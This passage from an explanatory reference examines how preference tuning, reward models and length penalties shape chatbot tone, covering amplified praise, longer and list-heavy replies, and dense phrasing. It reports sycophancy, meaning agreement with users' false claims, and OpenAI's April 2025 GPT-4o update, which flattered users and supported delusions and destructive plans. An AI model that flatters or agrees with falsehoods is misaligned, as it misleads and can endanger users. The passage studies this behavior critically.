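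The calculation assumes that praise adds the same 0.3 to every reply, and that praising replies are otherwise no better or worse than plain ones. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates both. Finally, it assumes that the starting share of praising replies is 2 percent for every message. If the share were 4 percent for half of the messages and zero for the rest, the average after training would be 23 percent instead of 29.

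Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the original form of preference tuning.) For any trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change in its share is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

Here p is the starting share of replies with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward ÷ β) for replies with and without it. The paper's β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value there means stronger pressure from the rewards. If p is zero, the share stays at zero, so preference tuning can increase praise only if the model already produces some. Supervised fine-tuning could introduce it, particularly if the example replies come from another chatbot that already praises people.

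The formula also shows why the raters' overall preference isn't enough to predict the outcome. In another invented case, nine out of ten praising replies to a message beat plain ones 60 percent of the time, but the tenth is badly misjudged and wins only 1 percent of the time. Raters pick praise in 54 percent of comparisons, yet praising replies have a slightly lower average reward than plain ones. Gentle training would therefore make praise rarer, while training with β = 0.1 would make it much more common by eliminating the misjudged compliments and multiplying the rest.

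### Longer replies

Length is the best-studied example of a small preference with a large effect. Singhal and colleagues trained a small Llama model with PPO on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both the better and the worse reply in each dialogue. The table shows how often the longer reply was preferred in each set and the results of training.

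| Data | Longer reply preferred | Average tokens before and after | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The researchers compared rewards before and after training among replies of similar length, to separate the effect of length from other improvements. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose among these replies, so nearly all of the model's overall gain came from writing more. Yet the human raters had picked the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time.

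The last two columns give win rates against the model before PPO. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a simple score for closeness to a target length, and the resulting model won about as often. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have favored long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight replies from the original WebGPT model won only 48 percent of the time, even though those replies were longer than the ones from length-only training.

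The reward models were part of the cause, because they exaggerated the raters' slight preference for longer replies. Among replies to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, far stronger than that preference would suggest. The reward models learned little from most pairs of replies, and the pairs they predicted confidently tended to be ones where raters had preferred the longer reply. This amplification is separate from the one in the worked example, which assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences faithfully.

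Balancing the data by length helped only in some cases. When Singhal and colleagues did this with the Stack data, the trained model wrote shorter answers than before PPO and beat the standard version in 57 percent of comparisons. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favored long replies after balancing.

### Cheerful replies

Chatbot Arena provides a large collection of human judgments about tone. On this website, a visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each a strength in place of a reward. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

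P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference)

The style difference covers length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists), each with its own γ. The length difference is the difference between the two replies' token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the replies are short. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

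In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five classes, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic, encouraging and cheerful, which is close to an eager tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral replies lost to every other class except negative. When the analysis controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

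In the worked example, a 64 percent preference for praise would raise the share of replies containing it from 2 percent to 87 percent. But the 64 percent figure probably overstates the effect of tone. These are simple win rates, so if the stronger models are also more cheerful, wins due to their other qualities are counted as wins for cheerfulness. Some requests also call for emotion. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

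Zhang and colleagues looked at more specific signs of eagerness in an earlier set of about 50,000 Arena votes. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5 percent of winning replies and 15.8 percent of losing ones, and affirmative phrases in 7.3 percent of winning replies and 6.5 percent of losing ones. If exclamation marks occurred independently in the two replies, people would have picked the reply with them about 55 percent of the time when only one reply had any. That is close to the preference in the worked example, though winning replies were also longer, which gave them more room for exclamation marks.

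To isolate each feature, Zhang and colleagues took 200 replies that contained it, removed it, and had seven preference models choose between the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with an exclamation mark 80.5 percent of the time and the version with an affirmative phrase, such as "Certainly!", 88.75 percent of the time. Four of the seven models preferred exclamation marks, but only three preferred affirmative phrases, and one well-known reward model chose the affirmative version just 28.5 percent of the time. Whether a chatbot is rewarded for such phrases therefore depends a good deal on which reward model its developers use.

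### Flattery on its own

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested praise most directly, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them more flattering. GPT-4o then rewrote each flattering version back into a plain one, so that both versions had gone through the model and differed mainly in the flattery. The paper calls this feature sycophancy, but its sample answer is mostly gushing praise, telling the user that they are "absolutely right to ask" and that their question is insightful.

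People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Four open reward models chose it no more often overall than people did, but they often made different choices from people on individual pairs.

This counts against the idea that human raters simply reward praise. It is also hard to reconcile with the Arena results, unless much of the 64 percent comes from better models being more cheerful. The results may also differ because Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so the compliments are for them, while the raters in the flattery experiment read compliments to somebody else, which may have sounded silly. The rewritten answers also overdo the flattery, and raters who dislike that may still enjoy a modest "good question".

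Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by models, so that chatbots do not inherit the raters' biases. But the three commercial judges in Bharadwaj's experiment would make the problem worse, at least for flattery. A developer who used them without correction would reward the flattering version in about four out of five pairs.

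Raters have a clearer preference for lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, people chose the reply with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one reply included a list. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. The reward models scored the reply with a list higher in 89.5 percent of the rewritten pairs, and their scores usually matched human raters' choices. Ratings could therefore contribute more to instruction-like phrasing, at least in its layout, than to praise.

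Zhang and colleagues showed that a bias toward lists and bold text in ratings can carry through to a chatbot's replies. They removed every comparison containing these features from a large dataset, then added a few in which the formatted reply won. When these examples made up only 0.7 percent of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept producing new replies for scoring during training, which gave it more chances to find what scored well. Nobody in these studies repeated the experiment with compliments, although the same design would work.

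### Overused words

Ratings might also affect vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times, an increase of more than 8,000 percent. (The base figure amounts to only one or two occurrences in the whole sample, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.)

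The researchers then tested whether people prefer the overused words. Llama Instruct wrote hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, and the researchers chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the overused words and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other words that people already associate with AI. Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the 400 participants came from countries there where English is widely used, mostly in Africa. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after excluding inattentive participants, people chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

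Juzek and Ward report this difference as highly significant, but their test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A regression in the same paper allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4 percent is only one and a half standard errors above an even split and could easily be due to chance. In the pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time.

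Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the most extreme increases. In the worked example, a preference of 52.4 percent raises a feature's share from 2 percent to about 5 percent when β is 0.1. An 80-fold increase would require a preference of about 61 percent for that word, or a much weaker penalty. Reward models may exaggerate preferences for certain words, as they do for length, but supervised fine-tuning could also have introduced the words.

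Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, tried to measure how much overuse arises after pretraining. They had base and tuned models from six families continue 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and counted how often each word appeared in a 50-word window of the human text (H), the base model's text (B) and the tuned model's text (T). The score for a word is

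min(T − H, T − B) − max(0, B − H)

A word scores high only if the tuned model uses it more than both people and the base model do, and the score falls if the base model already used it more than people do. In the paper's example, a word occurs in 10 percent of human windows, 12 percent of base windows and 20 percent of tuned windows. The tuned model's rate is therefore 10 points above the human rate and 8 points above the base model's. The score is the smaller gap, 8 points, minus the 2 points by which the base model exceeds the human rate, which leaves 6 points.

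"Furthermore" exceeded human use by an average of 7.7 points and had a score of 7.5, so nearly all of its overuse appeared after pretraining. "Additionally", "highlight" and "crucial" also scored high. "Suggest" was the most overused of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but it was not among the 20 highest scores, which indicates that base models already overused it to some extent. The tuned models were closer to human usage than their base models in five of the six families across all words, but further from it in four across only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

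The researchers call the score a measure of preference-stage shifts, but it compares base models with fully tuned ones, so it also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning. The results provide no evidence about eager openings, because the researchers deleted phrases such as "Certainly, here is" before counting. Words like "furthermore" and "crucial" belong to the informational style, so if raters do favor them, ratings contribute to that style as well.

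### Eager tone and sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with something false because the user believes it. Others also use the term for endorsing harmful ideas or for excessive praise. Praise and false agreement can occur separately. A gardener might tell a chatbot that mothballs are a safe way to protect tomatoes from squirrels. The reply "What a creative idea! Mothballs are poisonous, though, so please don't use them" is eager but corrects the mistake, while "Yes, that is a safe method" is sycophantic in the narrow sense without sounding eager. GPT-4 often starts its turns in generated phone calls with "absolutely", which could be eagerness or sycophancy, depending on what it was agreeing with.

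Shapira and colleagues measured how public reward models score sycophantic replies. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but training a chatbot with these rewards would still encourage it to agree with many false statements.

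The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Picking from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the rewards favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the prediction that optimization strengthens whichever behavior the reward model favors. The same mathematics applies to praise, but one would have to measure separately whether reward models favor it.

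Praise may spread more easily than false agreement. Raters who value accuracy have grounds to reject a false statement, which works against sycophancy. But a compliment at the start of a correct answer doesn't make the answer less accurate, so a rater who checks only the facts has no reason to mark it down. If raters like praise even slightly, there may be little to offset that preference.

The two problems also differ in what causes the bias. Shapira and colleagues report that Mrinank Sharma and others found raters more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. When the user is mistaken, raters might prefer agreement because they want to be supportive or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own messages, but they have not tested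 this. The pleasure of receiving a compliment can explain a preference for "Great question!", but a shared mistake can't.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out a difficulty that applies to both. Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much raters agree. If working conditions bias all the raters in the same way, they will agree, and the check will not detect the bias.

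Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a false claim by just enough to keep such agreement from becoming more common. In the worked example, the penalty for opening with praise would be 0.3, which would keep the share of praise at 2 percent. A program could probably detect a compliment in the first sentence more reliably than agreement with a false claim, which is often only implied. However, the penalty would also hold back deserved praise.

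### Good reasons to prefer warmth

Raters may be right to like some of these features. A longer answer can contain more useful information, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Both Singhal and colleagues and the Arena researchers acknowledge that longer answers may also be better ones, in which case controlling for length removes part of what makes an answer good. Arena voters are also the people the chatbot is meant to help, so if they enjoy a friendly reply, it benefits them.

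Ratings have also improved much more about chatbots than their tone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on both example replies and ratings. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. The example replies also contributed to these improvements, but raters who cared only about charm would have been unlikely to produce them.

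How developers ask for ratings also matters. In UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 scored replies separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, exclamation marks were slightly less common in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones (22.5 and 24.0 percent). In another dataset, where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, they were more common in the preferred replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking about specific qualities draws attention away from format, which would make raters less likely to reward punctuation along with a clear answer.

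A preference between two single replies may still be a poor guide to what people want from a long conversation. Raters who see only one exchange can't tell whether a compliment they liked would become tiresome by the tenth reply. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have put readers off because it stood out, and a repeated compliment could put people off for the same reason. The setting also matters, since long answers bothered people more when they listened to them than when they read them.

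Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their single questions may miss how flattery works over several turns. OpenAI partly blamed an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in 2025, on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Ratings of whole conversations would reflect users' annoyance at repeated compliments. But each rating would then cover dozens of replies, and the reward model would have to infer which ones had pleased or annoyed the user.

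## How the voice of released models has changed

Companies sometimes explain what they changed between two versions of a chatbot, so comparing released versions is another way to check whether tone depends on training choices. OpenAI did this in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea a user had, and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). On April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

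OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

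An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a flattering reply 0.5 less reward than a plain one, and the thumbs signal gives it 1 more. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the difference in reward is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2

At 60 percent of the weight, the difference is +0.1. If 20 percent of replies are flattering before training and β is 0.1, the formula for preference tuning gives 3 percent afterwards in the first case and 40 percent in the second, even though each signal scores flattery the same way in both.

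OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The trial before the launch had the same weakness. The few users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway.

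The users' approval fits the idea that compliments appeal more to the person receiving them than to an outside rater. But the trial measured how much people liked the whole update, and they may have liked it for other reasons.

The flattery appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI restored the old version, which is good evidence that training after pretraining can make a released chatbot much more eager. The evidence about which change was responsible is weaker. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment, says each change had looked beneficial individually, and did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal.

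### A habit that spread from one personality

OpenAI later traced an odder habit to a particular reward. From GPT-5.1 on, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) links this to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful mentor who was "passionately enthusiastic" about knowledge.

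The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

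The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI suspects that supervised fine-tuning reinforced the habit, because the company reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

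Compliments could spread in the same way. If a company rewards warmth in one personality, the model might say "Great question!" more often in all of them, and the company might then train the next model on those responses. OpenAI tracked only the creatures, so its investigation does not show whether enthusiasm spread too.

### How OpenAI has adjusted the tone since

After users complained that GPT-5 felt too cold, OpenAI deliberately made it use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said that internal tests showed no increase in flattery, so it evidently does not count some or all of these phrases as flattery.

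Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that the next model, GPT-5.1, was supposed to be "more enjoyable to talk to". Users then complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and their complaints led to the search for goblins. Most of the changes OpenAI announced in 2026 were towards a more restrained voice. The table draws on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) and Southern's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

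| Announced in 2026 | Model | Change, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, important information first |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less overly declarative phrasing |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emoji |
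| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses |
| August 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | More focused answers, less formatting, corrections where agreement would not help |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise by default |

These descriptions come from a company writing about its own products, and they don't count compliments, lists or offers. The August announcement does include sample replies to someone who asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answers in about 175 words with three bullet points, while GPT-5.6 Sol uses 70 words and no bullet points. When the person adds that they will leave at 5:30, the older model writes about 165 words and the newer one writes 50.

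OpenAI chose this example to advertise the new model, so it probably exaggerates the usual difference. Even the shorter replies are several times as long as the average turn in a Switchboard call. Neither model praises the question. The newer one ends its first answer by offering to watch the forecast and asking "Want me to?", so the closing offer still appears in a reply that OpenAI presents as an example of focus.

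Some changes to ChatGPT's voice mode affect how it sounds more than what words it uses. In June 2025, OpenAI announced subtler intonation, more realistic pauses and emphasis, and better expression of empathy and sarcasm. These changes could make an 80-word turn more pleasant to hear without making it more like a turn in a phone call.

Models from different developers also have different voices. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes a comparison of texts about diabetes, in which ChatGPT tended to be more formal and to write "glucose" where Gemini preferred "blood sugar". The topic can't explain the difference, but pretraining or later training could, since the two models differ in both.

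### Dense phrasing in recent models

A shorter answer isn't always easier to read. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (October 2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald investigated a widespread impression that AI-generated text has recently become harder to follow. They looked for constructions that earlier reading experiments had linked to difficulty. In the table, "calendar it" comes from Claude Fable 5, and the other examples are invented.

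| Feature | Example | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the tomatoes the squirrels ate" | "the tomatoes that the squirrels ate" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "a squirrel damage prevention plan" | "a plan to prevent damage by squirrels" |
| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | "put it in your calendar" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The netting forgot the back corner" | "The netting doesn't cover the back corner" |
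| Long distance between related words | "The **plants** by the shed where the squirrels live **died**" | "The **plants died**. They were by the shed where the squirrels live" |
| Rare word combinations | "your squirrel budget" | "how many tomatoes you can afford to lose" |

In an object relative clause, the noun being described is the object of the verb, as the tomatoes are here. The researchers adjusted the distance between related words for sentence length, because long sentences leave room for longer distances. They measured rare combinations by the share of word pairs that never occur in a reference collection of human text, and by perplexity under a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it.

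The sample includes text from nine large models: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. It also includes text from five small open models: the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Think version was trained to reason at length before answering.

There were three kinds of task:

- **Chat.** Twelve models each had ten conversations of up to 12 replies, on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user. A system prompt described the setting as casual and told nearly all the models to be "helpful, natural, and engaged".
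- **Coding.** The nine large models each worked on five real software projects, looking for bugs and discussing the fixes with a simulated owner.
- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments. For comparison, the researchers used 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

Clark and colleagues tested whether the content required such phrasing by having a program translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same meaning but changes the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it.

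Rare word combinations became less frequent after translation for almost all the large models in all three tasks. The same was largely true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, and object relative clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" became more frequent, which suggests the models tend to leave out the optional word. Stacked nouns and long distances showed a similar pattern in chat and coding but not in the essays, where the effects were generally smaller. The researchers speculate that long exchanges encourage compression more than single answers do.

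Translation programs tend to produce common wording, so translating text into another language and back would make almost any text a little plainer. But a general effect of translation should also have altered the text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model, which changed little on rare combinations.

The comparison with human writing is less complete. All nine large models used more rare word combinations than people did and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things, but only the essays allowed a comparison with human text on those features. The human essays were by teenagers, who may have written less adventurously than professional writers would. In chat, most of the nine models had longer distances, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that" than the human baseline.

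That baseline was film and television subtitles rather than recorded talk. One of the chat topics was whether to rent or buy a home, and film characters seldom explain subjects like mortgages. A model could therefore use more stacked nouns than the subtitles do even if it wrote exactly like a human adviser. The researchers measured features that slow readers down in other experiments, but they did not ask anyone to read the models' answers, so they did not measure how well people understood them.

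### Where the density might come from

Comparing the Olmo models gives some indication of when these features appear. The difference between original and translated text was larger for Instruct than for the base model, and larger still for Think, whose effects were as large as those of the frontier models. The base model was closest to ordinary human wording, as it was in the comparisons of Llama before and after instruction tuning.

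Clark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leads models to pack more information into their wording, even if it is harder to read. A program that checks a proof gives the same reward whether or not a person could follow the wording. A model can also hold only a limited amount of text at once, and long solutions use up that space, so training could favor denser wording.

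The Olmo trend fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think both went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the presence or absence of this training can't explain the difference between them. An earlier token-by-token comparison also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics changed few words, mostly ones tied to calculation.

The researchers therefore tested the idea directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event, such as who mailed what to whom, into one English sentence. The reward was

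(1 if the sentence is correct and well formed, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

where λ sets the penalty for length. Each event allowed two equally correct sentences, and in three of the four constructions used for training, one was a token shorter. For example, the model could write "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife", and "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong".

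Some runs also had a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength β as in preference tuning. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of the shorter version by

exp(λ × tokens saved ÷ β)

With β = 0.04 and the largest penalty, λ = 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter version by about 12. A model that had used both versions equally often would now choose the shorter one 92 percent of the time. A small penalty per token can therefore change grammar as much as a small preference for praise changes tone.

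In the experiment, the shorter versions became more common as the length penalty grew. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, any length penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98 percent of the time. People vary more, and tend to include "that" when the following words are harder to predict, which helps the reader.

The habit carried over only partly to constructions outside the training set. The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", but only one of four unrelated constructions changed. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only when it was trained without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It did not start to prefer "to" over "in order to", or active sentences over longer passive ones. It already nearly always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies".

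This supports only the narrow claim that penalizing a model for length can make it drop optional words. It doesn't show that such a penalty produces stacked nouns or verbs like "calendar", because they were of little use in the task. The penalty was also explicit, whereas verifiable rewards don't penalize length by themselves. Companies rarely disclose whether they add a length penalty.

AI companies have a commercial reason to want fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes better results "with fewer output tokens", which let customers do more within their usage limits. At the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the models "very token-efficient" but admitted that the company had more work to do to make them "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

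Models can get better without their phrasing becoming denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and tasks, and in eight of them the 95 percent intervals did not overlap. Clark and colleagues collected the text from the two models less than three weeks apart. They can't tell what Anthropic changed.

### Padding and compression together

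Ratings tend to reward longer replies, while a cost per token rewards shorter ones, so it may seem odd to blame both for the way chatbots write. But a reply can be padded and compressed at once, because padding adds things that nobody asked for and compression reduces the number of words spent on each. Here is an invented reply to the remark about tomatoes and squirrels:

> Love this plan! The fence gap problem keeps inviting squirrels. Mesh it tonight. Want me to draw a layout?

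These 19 words contain a compliment, three stacked nouns, a fence problem described as if it were a host, a verb made from a noun, a command and an offer of help. The reply is less than a third as long as the one at the start of this reference, but it is still eager, dense and instructive. Making a chatbot more concise does not by itself make it more conversational.

The most recognizable signs of chatbot prose have weakened. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the marketing firm Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics by nine models. The average strength of 11 well-known signs, such as "delve", fell by 21 to 50 percent within the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. GPT-6 Astra used such signs 29 percent less often than people, and it used em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT.

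Less familiar habits have replaced some of the best-known ones. GPT-6 Astra used phrases like "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" 13 times as often. Druck found that about 65 percent of the overused words and phrases were specific to a single model family. Claude Opus 5's overall choice of words was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's, but GPT-6 Astra's was further from it than GPT-4.1's. Human articles were also still more personable and informal, so the informational style seems to have persisted even as some of its best-known vocabulary faded.

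Changes in the eager tone are harder to track, since articles have no user to praise. Clark and colleagues produced 1,428 chat replies, but they did not count compliments, offers of help or words like "oh" in them, or measure how often a model gave advice when the user had only made a remark. OpenAI's announcements suggest that lists and closing teasers have become rarer in ChatGPT, but without published counts for successive versions, nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

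### A figure of speech that depends on genre

Phrases like "This is not a course. It is a journey" are another familiar sign of chatbot writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) calls this figure epanorthosis, the classical rhetorical term for correcting what one has just said. Boggia counted three forms of it ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y") in human texts and in texts by three sizes of Claude. The table gives the rate per 10,000 words.

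| Genre | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

Claude used the figure more than twice as often as people in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers. A single average over all genres would hide both differences. They were the only two that were statistically significant, and Boggia notes that neither would remain so after correcting for testing seven genres. The human speeches include some by Jefferson and Lincoln, so part of the gap in speeches may reflect a change in fashion since the nineteenth century.

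The counting method may also distort the comparison. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the program by hand, 82 percent of the cases it found in model text were genuine, compared with 17 percent in human text, where most were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version made similar errors, the genuine rates in informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude. The apparent underuse would then almost disappear, and the overuse in speeches would become much larger.

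Druck's high figure for "rather than" and "not just" in articles is for GPT-6 Astra, so it need not conflict with Claude's low rates in journalism and encyclopedia articles. Claude Opus 5 used a related pattern, "less like a … and more like", about 105 times as often as people, but Boggia's program does not look for that wording.

Boggia blames promotional web text and, above all, preference tuning, but did not compare any base model with its tuned version, so the study does not test either cause. The study does show that later training can easily change the habit. When Boggia fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 797 plain Italian replies, the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. An earlier attempt with DPO and fewer examples had raised it slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9.

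Boggia then varied the strength of the fine-tuning. At three quarters of full strength, the model's argumentative texts had 12.3 cases per 10,000 words, close to the figure of about 12 in a human Italian text. Its speeches had none, compared with about 14 in human speeches.
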